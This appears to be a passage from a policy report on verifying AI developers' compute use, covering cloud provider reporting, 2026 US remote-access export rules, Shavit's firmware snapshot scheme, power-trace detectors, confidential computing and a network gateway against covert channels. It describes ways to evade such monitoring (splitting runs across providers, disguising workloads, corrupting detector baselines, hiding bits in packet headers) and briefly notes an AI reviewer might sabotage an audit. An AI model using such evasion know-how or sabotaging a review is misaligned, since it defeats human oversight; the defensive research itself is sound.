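Once chips had disappeared, though, the insurer would save money if nobody found out, and unlike most accidents, a successful diversion doesn't draw attention. So insurers might be good at screening customers, but BIS or an auditor it assigned would still need to count the chips.

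### What would the checkers learn?

Auditors would see where companies keep their chips and how many they have, and might learn who their customers are. An auditor that worked for several competing cloud companies could leak one's plans to another, and its files would interest foreign intelligence agencies. BIS could reduce these risks by limiting auditors to serial numbers, attestation results and photographs of racks, with no access to customers' data.

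Giving the work to BIS would not remove this risk. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department's inspector general simulated cyberattacks on BIS, which did not detect them until the testers deliberately set off alerts. Even then, BIS failed to remove the testers from its networks. Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies and auditors upload inspection reports, inventories and customer checks to a single BIS platform, so a successful attack on it could expose the whole industry's records.

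Auditors could instead keep the detailed files and send BIS only their results and any discrepancies. A break-in at one auditor would then expose only that auditor's clients. But careless or corrupt auditors would be harder to spot from summaries, so BIS would need the right to demand the complete file for any inspection, without telling the auditor in advance which ones it would pick.

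## What can cloud providers see, and what should they report?

Sales records and location checks don't identify a customer who rents AI chips, but the cloud provider knows whom it bills. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. Banks already do something similar when they look for money laundering, and far fewer companies can host the training of a frontier model than can run a bank. The proposal gives providers four roles:

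- Security. Providers protect customers' model weights and other secrets from theft. Heim and colleagues thought the usual precautions would stop most opportunistic attackers but not hackers backed by a state.
- Record keeping. Providers keep track of who used how much compute, so that investigators can later trace a harmful model to its developer.
- Verification. Providers check customers' identities and compare what customers declare with what the machines are doing.
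- Enforcement. Providers refuse, slow or cut off service to customers who break the rules. They can already do this to a whole account, but blocking one particular model would mean looking at the customer's code or data.

In Executive Order 14110, President Biden told US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made providers verify the identity of every foreign customer. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover domestic developers of frontier models too. Commerce had not finalised its rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. US policy on cloud customers has since developed mainly through export controls.

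### Billing, telemetry and code

What a provider can usefully report depends on which of its records it examines. The table is adapted from one by Heim and colleagues.

| Records | Examples | What they help show | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | False details or a front company |
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Very hard to falsify, but the customer can use several providers |
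| Machine telemetry | Power draw, chip utilisation, network traffic | How much compute the customer did use, and whether it looks like training | Changing the pattern of the work, usually at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Training data, model design, test results | What the customer trained, and how | Providers do not normally look |

Providers already have most of the information in the first three rows. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that the providers often collected telemetry to improve their services. Some contracts limit this collection. A customer who rents "bare metal" servers controls all the software on them, so the provider can't take measurements from inside the machine, but it still runs the network and can meter the power.

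Cloud providers look at a customer's code and data only when the customer permits it, when the law requires it, or when it is necessary to keep the machines running. Heim and colleagues consider routine access unacceptable and hope that confidential computing will eventually make it unnecessary.

### What can a bill show?

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the provider assumes 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips average 40% of their top speed. The customer's total is then

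10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations,

which is three times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The 40% is a guess, because a bill for chip-hours doesn't show how heavily the chips were used. But at full utilisation the total would be 7.8 × 10^25, so the customer would have to keep average utilisation below 13% to stay under 10^25. The provider can therefore be fairly confident that this customer performed enough operations to cross the threshold.

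The provider can't tell from the bill whether the customer crossed the threshold in a single training run. The customer could have used the same 90 days to train ten smaller models with 3 × 10^24 operations each, or to answer users' questions with a model trained elsewhere. Billing records do put an upper limit on the size of any run at that provider, which is enough to rule out almost all of its customers and justify questioning the rest.

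The limit no longer holds if the customer uses several providers. With 2,500 chips at each of four companies, the customer would perform about 7.8 × 10^24 operations at each, and none of the four would see a total above 10^25. The customer could also keep all 10,000 chips together and move the partly trained model to a new provider every four weeks. Heim and colleagues suggest detecting these moves by recording the rate of computation as well as the total, since 10,000 chips stand out even in a short rental. This does less to detect a customer who splits the chips among providers, because the rate at each one is lower.

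Heim and colleagues expected such splitting to be impractical because each new generation of models, they reasoned, needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold sits just above current models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers. This argument depends on governments raising the threshold as models grow. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is now well below what leading developers use, and in the example four providers were enough. A lower threshold covers more developers, but the argument is weaker for a model only somewhat above the threshold, which can be split among fewer providers.

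### Does the work look like training?

Telemetry can narrow down what the customer was doing. According to Heim and colleagues, large training runs keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy. The chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns and send little to the outside internet. A service answering users' questions has more outside traffic, and demand for it rises and falls.

Researchers have reported 95% accuracy for software of this kind at telling ten model designs apart in a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. That task is quite different from finding an undeclared frontier run in a commercial data centre. Researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, so their data were probably tidier than a provider's would be.

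Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. If a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs in a year and ten of them are undeclared training runs, software that errs 5% of the time will flag nine or ten of those, along with about 50 innocent jobs. A regulator that received all of these reports would spend most of its time on customers who had done nothing wrong. Heim and colleagues propose that providers first ask customers to declare what they are running, use the software to check the declarations, and follow up on doubtful cases before reporting anyone.

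A customer can also disguise the work by using unusual number formats, generating fake outside traffic or leaving chips underused. All of these waste compute, which may deter a customer whose run costs tens of millions of dollars, but would be less of a deterrent to a state-backed developer that cares more about secrecy than cost. Training methods also change for innocent reasons. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces large amounts of output during training, which makes part of the job resemble ordinary use. Providers would therefore have to keep retesting the software on current methods.

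### Finding out who the customer is

These totals are of little use if one developer can appear as five customers. A know-your-customer check is supposed to prevent this. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes an enhanced version for high-risk chip buyers, which would also suit cloud customers. The seller collects the buyer's registration number, parent companies, major shareholders, directors and intended use, and records where the computing will happen. It then compares the names with US sanctions and export-control lists, often using commercial software that searches corporate records for hidden links.

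The software is only as reliable as its records, and a well-funded customer can buy an existing company with a plausible business. *Near-Term Verification Methods* therefore also suggests comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. For example, a small biology laboratory with an enormous compute bill should prompt questions.

Cloud providers have an advantage over chip exporters because they can check a customer more than once. An exporter checks the buyer before the sale and may never deal with it again, whereas a cloud customer has to keep paying and logging in. The provider can repeat the check when ownership changes or usage jumps, and end the service if the customer's answers are unsatisfactory. Only a few customers need thorough checks, because few rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

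### Auditing how much compute each customer received

A compute provisioning audit adds up the compute that a provider supplied to each customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes that the provider gather its billing records and its logs of which customer had which chips. For each job, the provider would multiply the chips' peak speed by their utilisation, the number of chips and the seconds in use. It would then add up the results for each customer, check the total against the chip-hours it billed, and report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

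Despite the name, the provider does nearly all of this work itself. An auditor who only checked the provider's calculations would miss a customer the provider had left out. A better test would start from the hardware. If Nvidia's sales records show that a provider owns 20,000 chips, and its report accounts for customers using 12,000, the auditor should ask about the other 8,000. They may have been idle, under repair or reserved for the provider's own staff, but the provider would have to show which.

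Reports from different providers also have to reach the same place. *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests a system like the one US banks use to share signs of fraud. Heim and colleagues, who worry about privacy, suggest that providers might report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would not be enough to detect training runs split across providers, because each provider may see nothing suspicious. Detecting those runs requires providers to routinely report large customers, including ones who appear innocent, so that someone can combine the reports.

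Those reports could list only the customer's verified identity and owners, the number and type of chips, and the hours used. If every provider reported any customer that used more than 10^24 operations in a quarter, the customer in the example would need 32 providers to stay out of the records. Providers could keep telemetry to themselves unless a regulator had a reason to ask for it, and they would not need to report code or data. The drawback is that the reports would create another sensitive central file, on the computing use of every large AI developer.

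### What US rules now require

BIS said in a 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that it did not treat cloud computing as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore usually rent the same chip in Malaysia.

BIS had some indirect powers. In May 2025 it advised that Americans may need a licence to provide services for training AI models if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company from an arms-embargoed country. Its January 2026 conditions for selling certain chips to China require the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter doesn't control the Chinese company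 that does this screening.

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China. Data centres and chip exporters must therefore check who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. An overseas data centre that takes on such customers after receiving the chips needs a licence at that point. Data centres already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one or "face future export restrictions".

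The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. If the chips in the example reach 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, each scores 16,000, and 750 of them reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, those 750 chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. The BIS threshold therefore covers much smaller customers than the EU's rule does. It is also based on capacity, which a provider can read from its own contracts, rather than the total number of operations used in one training run.

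Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work over a network as a single system. Unconnected sites apparently count separately. A Chinese developer might therefore rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated providers without any of them needing a licence. Training one model across all ten would be slow and awkward, but the developer could easily use the chips to run separate experiments or serve users.

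The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts on a social network. The licence requirement therefore depends on what the chips compute, which billing records cannot show. A provider that relies on the exemption will need at least a signed declaration from the customer, and preferably telemetry consistent with that declaration.

Congress may go further than the November rule, which works through the export and transfer of chips and so does not appear to reach a Chinese company renting chips that stay in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license and penalise remote access directly, as *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025,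 but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that its text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. By mid-November 2026 only the House had passed the bill, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported.

The Cloud Security Act, the other bill on rented chips, is milder. IANS reports that it would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse. This might help a provider that wants to report but worries about breaking a promise of confidentiality, though it wouldn't make a provider report a customer it would rather keep.

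### Chips in return for monitoring

Some data centres accept monitoring because it makes chips easier to obtain. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began a validated end-user programme for data centres. An approved operator can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, in return for giving BIS inventory logs and regular reports, which BIS checks. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule of January 2025, revised the programme. The November 2026 rule rescinded most of that framework, but the programme does not depend on it.

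The November rule offers a similar bargain in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries where it newly requires licences because of the risk of smuggling. Chips going to US-headquartered companies there are exempt if someone files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Whoever exports or transfers the chips must file the reports, according to Morrison Foerster, so the cloud company may not be the one reporting.

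Microsoft's partnership with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, puts more of the work on a cloud provider. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and as part of the agreement the two companies gave security assurances to the US and Emirati governments. Microsoft told Reuters the following month that it could fine G42 for breaking the terms and enforce the fines through arbitration in London. It later got US licences to ship Nvidia chips to data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

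Microsoft therefore checks G42, and the Commerce Department can hold Microsoft to the terms of its licences. Microsoft knows how to run a data centre, and the risk of losing its export licences gives it a reason to check carefully. But it also owns part of G42, and a serious violation would embarrass both companies. In February 2026 G42 announced its own assurance framework, meant to make its compute use more transparent to the United States and its partners. Because G42 is the company being monitored, its framework would be more convincing if an outside auditor tested it.

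### When the provider has a stake in the answer

Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Such ties are common among frontier AI companies. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. If a regulator halted a training run at one of these developers, the provider would lose fees from a large customer and some of the value of its stake.

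Monitoring creates a different problem for customers when the provider also builds its own models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell compute to companies whose models compete with theirs. Telemetry detailed enough to reveal a secret training run would also show the provider the size and timing of a rival's ordinary one. Providers required to monitor customers should therefore have to keep the results from their own model developers, and the regulator should check that they do.

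Google's reports on its own TPUs would also be hard to check, because Nvidia's sales records don't cover those chips. The companies that manufacture TPUs could supply an independent count.

Smaller providers can have conflicts of interest too. Megaspeed, for example, rents out chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. A business that depends on such customers has little reason to look closely at who owns them. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks on providers, and perhaps licences that a provider could lose for false reporting.

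Developers that run their own data centres, as Meta does, have no provider to report on them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing, so that a company could not escape them by claiming to have no customers. Because the developer would then be reporting on itself, Heim and colleagues also suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

Chip purchases can partly replace the missing bill. A developer that owns 10,000 of the chips in the example can perform at most about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year across all its projects. Regulators could get that figure from the seller without entering the building, and the site's electricity use would roughly indicate how busy the chips had been. They would need access to the developer's own systems to learn whether it had used the chips for one large model or many small ones.

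## How can an outsider check an AI developer's compute use without seeing its secrets?

Sales and power records can show how much computing a developer could have done, but not what it did. To find that out, a verifier has to examine the training code, the data and the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. These are a developer's most valuable secrets, since anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that giving auditors deeper access could expose such assets to leaks, theft or sabotage. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this information could be as sensitive for governments as the location of their nuclear weapons, if they ever need to verify each other's AI work.

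An honest developer might therefore refuse a check, and a verifier could not easily tell it from a developer with something to hide.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to confirm both that a developer described its declared work accurately and that the developer's chips did nothing else.

### Shavit's scheme

The most detailed early proposal for doing both came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). It works as follows:

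1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's own storage. The firmware also logs a hash of the copy, either on the chip or on a server the verifier trusts.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run: the code and settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved along the way. At first the verifier receives only hashes of this record.
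3. The verifier picks chips at random and inspects them. It confirms the serial numbers, reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
4. For each logged hash, the developer has to identify the training record that explains it.
5. The developer loads the real record onto a small cluster of chips that both sides trust. The cluster confirms that the record matches the hashes, starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next segment of training and compares the result with what the chip logged.
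6. If they agree, the cluster checks the record against the rules, for example by adding up the operations or testing the finished model. The verifier learns only whether the developer passed.

The weights make a good fingerprint because a chip holds millions or billions of them, and their values depend on all the data and settings used so far. If a developer hides a run, its chips will hold hashes that don't match any honest record, so it has to forge one. The weights have to be copied at random moments, or the developer could load a different model just beforehand.

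A developer could try simple forgeries, such as claiming that the logged weights were the random starting point of a run that had not yet begun, or reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit would prevent both by requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, which the verifier can check. To show that it didn't invent training data afterwards to fit the result, the developer could also log a hash of the data before the run starts. This doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data during training, and that is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training frontier models.

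### How many chips would the verifier have to check?

The arithmetic is the same as for an auditor looking for missing chips. If a hidden run uses a share *q* of the developer's chips, *n* random checks will hit at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Hidden run's share of the fleet | Chance that 60 checks hit it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
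| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Because the formula does not depend on fleet size, sixty checks are as likely to catch a hidden run in a fleet of a million chips as in one of 10,000, provided the run uses 5% of the chips in each case. The same formula applies to sampling records of network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false reporting if it affected 0.1% of records.

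A large fleet still makes it easier to hide a run of a given size. A run on 5,000 chips uses 5% of a fleet of 100,000 but only 0.5% of a fleet of a million, so the verifier would need 598 checks instead of 59. Running more slowly on fewer chips barely helps the developer hide it, because each chip then goes through more rounds of inspection. Shavit found that slowing down in this way lowered the chance of detection by less than 5%.

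Checking a chip used in the hidden run helps only if the chip logged a snapshot during that run. If chips log one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that spends 30 days on the run has a 95% chance of logging at least one, which raises the number of checks needed from 59 to 62. If the run lasts only ten days, the chance falls to 63% and the verifier needs 94 checks. A snapshot taken before the run crossed the legal limit doesn't show a violation, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit.

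Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world's AI chips. Suppose there are 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of finding a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips, which would require roughly twice as many inspectors if the chips were equally fast. Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would cut the number of inspectors by a factor of ten.

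These numbers depend on three assumptions. One is that the developer has declared all its chips, since the verifier can't sample a chip that is missing from its list. A registry or the chip makers' sales records could help reveal undeclared chips.

The verifier must also be able to trust the logs. An owner with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat a chip's firmware checks, so Shavit relies on inspectors to find the damage that tampering usually leaves. But many chips would not have the logging firmware. Data centres also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to distinguish this from training. He would exempt some chips until someone finds a simple way to do so. However, a developer that could exempt 10% of its chips could do a training run that uses 5% of them entirely on exempt chips.

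Finally, the calculation assumes that the verifier will recognise the hidden run whenever it checks one of the run's chips. Suppose it recognises a forged record only half the time. If its mistakes are independent, 60 checks would catch a run on 5% of the chips with 78% probability instead of 95%. But the mistakes probably would not be independent. A forgery good enough to fool the verifier about one chip might fool it about every chip in the run, and then checking more of them would not help.

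### What have researchers built since 2023?

Researchers have made the most progress on comparing a training record with the model it supposedly produced. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found a test based on memorisation that needs little compute. A model does slightly better on data it has just trained on than on new data, and this advantage fades as training continues, so the advantage for any segment of the data should be largest at the checkpoint saved immediately after training on it. This pattern appeared in experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, all small by current standards. A checkpoint that the developer had made up should not show it.

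The verifier can run this test on every segment and save the compute-intensive re-runs for suspicious ones, so checking can add as little as 1.3% to the compute used for the original training. The tests would almost certainly miss a change to a few training examples. This is a minor problem for a rule about how much compute a developer may use, but a serious one for a rule against hidden backdoors, which may take only a few examples to plant. Choi and colleagues also assumed that the verifier could see the data and weights, and left secrecy to future work.

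Repeating a training segment exactly is hard because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different GPUs add in different orders. Even when nobody cheats, two runs of the same training steps gradually drift apart. Shavit's scheme therefore accepts weights that are close enough to the logged ones, which makes forgery somewhat easier.

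Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) eliminated the drift in *OPEN-1B* by fixing the order of every operation. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s for about four weeks, and published a tool that lets anyone repeat any training step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result. Training this way cost about five times as much as training with optimised software, which few frontier developers would accept. The training data was public, so the project did not test whether an auditor could repeat the steps without seeing the data.

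*Hawkeye* (2026) suggests a way to avoid some of that slowdown. Its method exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia's GPUs on an ordinary processor, so the developer could train at full speed and the verifier could repeat the calculations afterwards. The method succeeded in every test on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. But the verifier would also need to reproduce the rest of each training step, including the order in which thousands of chips combined their results.

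Other researchers have tried to detect training that has no record. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The detection software learned only the current patterns of the declared work (running a model for users or sitting idle) and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

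This approach seems more promising than teaching software to recognise AI training from examples. Kimpson cites two earlier detectors that were taught this way, which were 97% and 98% accurate in their main tests. One detected only 43% of training when the operator used a disguise that was not among its examples.

However, the test used only one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, and nobody adapted the disguises to the detector. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a verifier would probably have to ignore alarms unless they came from many chips at once.

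A dishonest operator could also corrupt the reference recording by secretly training while the verifier records the declared work. In one test, adding 18 periods of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold stopped the software from detecting one of the disguises, without causing any false alarms.

The probe does not read the weights or the code. But attackers have extracted secret keys by measuring a chip's power consumption, so a developer might not want detailed recordings to leave the building.

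The rest of Shavit's scheme has progressed less. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed trusted clusters and tests for forged training records among the unsolved problems. They expected that cheaters could evade the technical methods until there was substantial progress on such problems.

### Three ways to limit what the verifier sees

Even if the verifier never sees the developer's secrets, someone or something else has to examine them. This could be a protected area on a chip, a separate cluster or a human inspector.

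| Method | Who runs it | What the verifier receives | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | A cloud provider or the developer hosts the machine; the chip maker vouches for it | The output of a program both sides approved | Potentially everything, if someone breaks the chip's protection or the program has a flaw |
| Verification cluster | A third party, or both sides together | A verdict, such as pass or fail | Very little through the verdict; potentially everything through a hidden connection |
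| Vetted inspectors | A regulator or treaty body, with the developer watching | The inspectors' findings | Whatever the inspectors remember or manage to take out |

The best recent evidence on confidential computing comes from a test of a model's behaviour rather than a developer's compute use. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing organisation, wanted to put confidential test questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without showing them to Google, and Google did not want to hand over the model's weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the questions and weights were sent in encrypted form to a protected area on a machine with one H100 in Google's cloud, where the test was run.

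Such a protected area does not by itself keep secrets in. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that software inside it can still write to a disk or send data over a network, so both sides need to check what the software does. This check is harder when the software is itself secret. Trask and colleagues propose that each side hide the sensitive parts of its code but prove that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

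In the pilot, that proved too difficult for Google's code. Some of it was proprietary, so AVERI could not confirm everything the program did, but it accepted the arrangement anyway. AVERI also had to trust Google because Google owned the model, hosted the machine, and signed and verified the attestation report. Partners may accept that, but a regulator investigating Google would want someone else to host the machine and verify the report.

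A verifier could use the same method to repeat a segment of training, though a segment from a frontier run would need many more chips. Trask and colleagues plan to try larger clusters. They found that the main bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, not hardware speed. Confidential computing also remains vulnerable to an owner with physical access to the hardware.

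A verification cluster depends less on the chip's own protection. Shavit's version has no outside connection and no permanent storage, and either a neutral third party runs it or the two sides oversee it together. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that confidential data should not leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. The verifier would receive only information that both sides agreed on beforehand. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the forum version of the same proposal, adds that the system should not make the site less secure.

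If the cluster is at the developer's site, the data can stay there, but the developer controls the building and has more opportunities to tamper with the equipment. A neutral site makes tampering harder, but the developer has to send its secrets there.

A pass-or-fail answer contains one bit of information. A thousand answers add up to 125 bytes, whereas a single checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. The verifier therefore can't steal a model this way, but it could still learn something valuable, such as whether a developer had trained on a particular set of military documents. Both sides should agree on the questions in advance and limit how often the verifier can ask them.

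The verifier, by contrast, worries that someone has rigged the cluster to pass everything. It could test for this by occasionally submitting records it knows to be false, as long as the cluster's operators couldn't tell them from real ones.

Human inspectors need the least new technology. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes controls that would also suit outside inspectors. Reviewers would use computers with the clipboard, external drives and screen capture disabled, and the system would log everything they did. For the most sensitive material, they would have to work in a secure room at the developer's headquarters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) outlines an arrangement in which the developer watches the inspector, who can take away only what they remember.

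An inspector couldn't memorise a model's weights, but an expert could remember a new training method after reading a page of code, and might later work for a competitor. Inspectors who don't understand the code would be less of a risk, but also easier to fool. Criminal penalties for leaks and rules on inspectors' future employment would help, but are unlikely to satisfy a government worried about foreign spies.

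An AI system could eventually replace the human inspector. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests having AI systems review a developer's code and report only findings that bear on compliance, such as the presence of a prohibited training method. No other information would need to leave the developer's site. But someone would have to make sure that the AI reviewer saw all the code, hadn't been manipulated by the developer, and wasn't trying to sabotage the review.

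Inspectors can also do jobs that a cluster can't, such as opening a server to look for tampering. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues think reliable monitoring will probably require this access. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the inspections could leak sensitive information, but they accept that risk to prevent a catastrophe. A government that thinks the danger of catastrophe is smaller would probably want to start with the cluster.

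### What would developers have to do?

All three methods depend on the developer's cooperation. The developer would have to declare what its chips are doing, keep records that a verifier can test, and let inspectors in.

A useful declaration would list each large job, the chips it used, when it ran and whether it was training a model or serving users. If the verifier planned to monitor power as Kimpson did, the developer would also have to run examples of its declared work under supervision while the power use was recorded. The verifier would need to confirm what the chips were running during those recordings, because corrupted recordings could let the developer hide training later.

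Record-keeping would be more burdensome, because the developer would need to keep the code, the data order, the random seeds and regular checkpoints. At 5 terabytes each, 200 checkpoints would fill a petabyte. Shavit points out that the developer would have to keep these records for small runs too, because an inspector can't tell from one chip's snapshot how large the run was. He expected developers to accept a 1% increase in training costs much more readily than a 20% increase.

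The developer should also hand over hashes of its records before it knows which chips the verifier will inspect. Otherwise it could write a new record to fit whatever the verifier found. The hashes should go somewhere the developer can't change them, since a developer that controls its own log can show different versions to different people or pass off an old version as current.

Scher suggests stationing auditors full-time at the organisations most likely to break the rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. An auditor who is there every day could notice things missing from the records, such as a team whose work nobody will explain. But the auditor might become too friendly with the staff, so the regulator should probably rotate auditors between companies.

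Developers' employees could also provide evidence. Scher proposes that at least five people from different divisions regularly sign statements that the company is doing no prohibited research. This would force a dishonest company to involve more people in the lie, any of whom could report it. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews, partly because they need relatively little preparation, but how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

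Human sources would be especially useful for finding work too small to show up in compute checks. Scher cites an analysis of the new techniques behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the techniques took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, a verifier would have to check more than 31,000 chips at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of eight used for such work.

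Developers could take some of these steps before any law requires them. Shavit suggests that companies publish hashes of the records of their large training runs and help one another test them. This would give a later inspector a record that the company could no longer rewrite, but it would not rule out other training runs.

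## What changes when rival states must rely on the same equipment?

A company has to accept the monitoring equipment that its own government prescribes, but a rival state can refuse it. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training and used Nvidia's attestation to check each other's data centres, Chinese officials checking a data centre in Texas would have to trust reports that the US government could have ordered Nvidia to falsify. China's internet regulator has already summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors.

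Changing the supplier doesn't solve the problem. If China built the device for Texas, the Americans would worry that it was copying model weights, while the Chinese would worry that the Americans, who have the device in their building all year, had opened it and made it falsely report compliance. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because what a state reveals to show compliance may make it less secure. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work.

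Researchers have proposed two main kinds of equipment that rival states could both rely on. One goes on the data centre's network cables, and the other goes in a sealed box with each AI chip.

### A gateway on the cables

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Naci Cankaya and four colleagues first published in April 2026, describes a "Secure Gateway Device" for every link between a data centre and the outside world. It doesn't stop the chips from doing forbidden work. Instead, it makes it hard to get the results out of the building unnoticed. It works as follows:

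1. The data centre decrypts incoming traffic, and the gateway receives it just afterwards. Outgoing traffic takes the same route in reverse.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely, because the operator could hide messages there. Choosing between two port numbers, for example, sends one bit per connection. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day.
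3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message either.
4. It computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
5. The operator stores the original data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure cluster, which re-runs the work.

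The replacement values in the headers have to be random, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore generate them together. Each side picks a number, *a* or *b*, and commits to it before seeing the other's. They then reveal both and use

*r* = *a* ⊕ *b*,

which has a 1 wherever the bits of *a* and *b* differ and a 0 elsewhere. As long as one side chose at random, *r* is random too. The two sides prepare these numbers in bulk beforehand and use them in a fixed order, so the procedure doesn't delay the traffic.

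The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. The operator doesn't have to trust this processor, because an optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything it sends. The operator can compute the same hashes from its own data and check whether anything else is being sent. The processor could still leak information by varying the timing or the light itself, so the hashes also pass through a device the operator controls, which receives and retransmits them. The verifier doesn't trust that device, so another splitter lets the verifier's processor check that the hashes came out unchanged.

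Both sides do have to trust the splitters. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, with no logic that could hide a secret function. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which Cankaya wrote for MIRI in June 2026, suggests inspecting the splitters under a microscope and making them easy to swap, so that either side could take one to a laboratory at a moment's notice.

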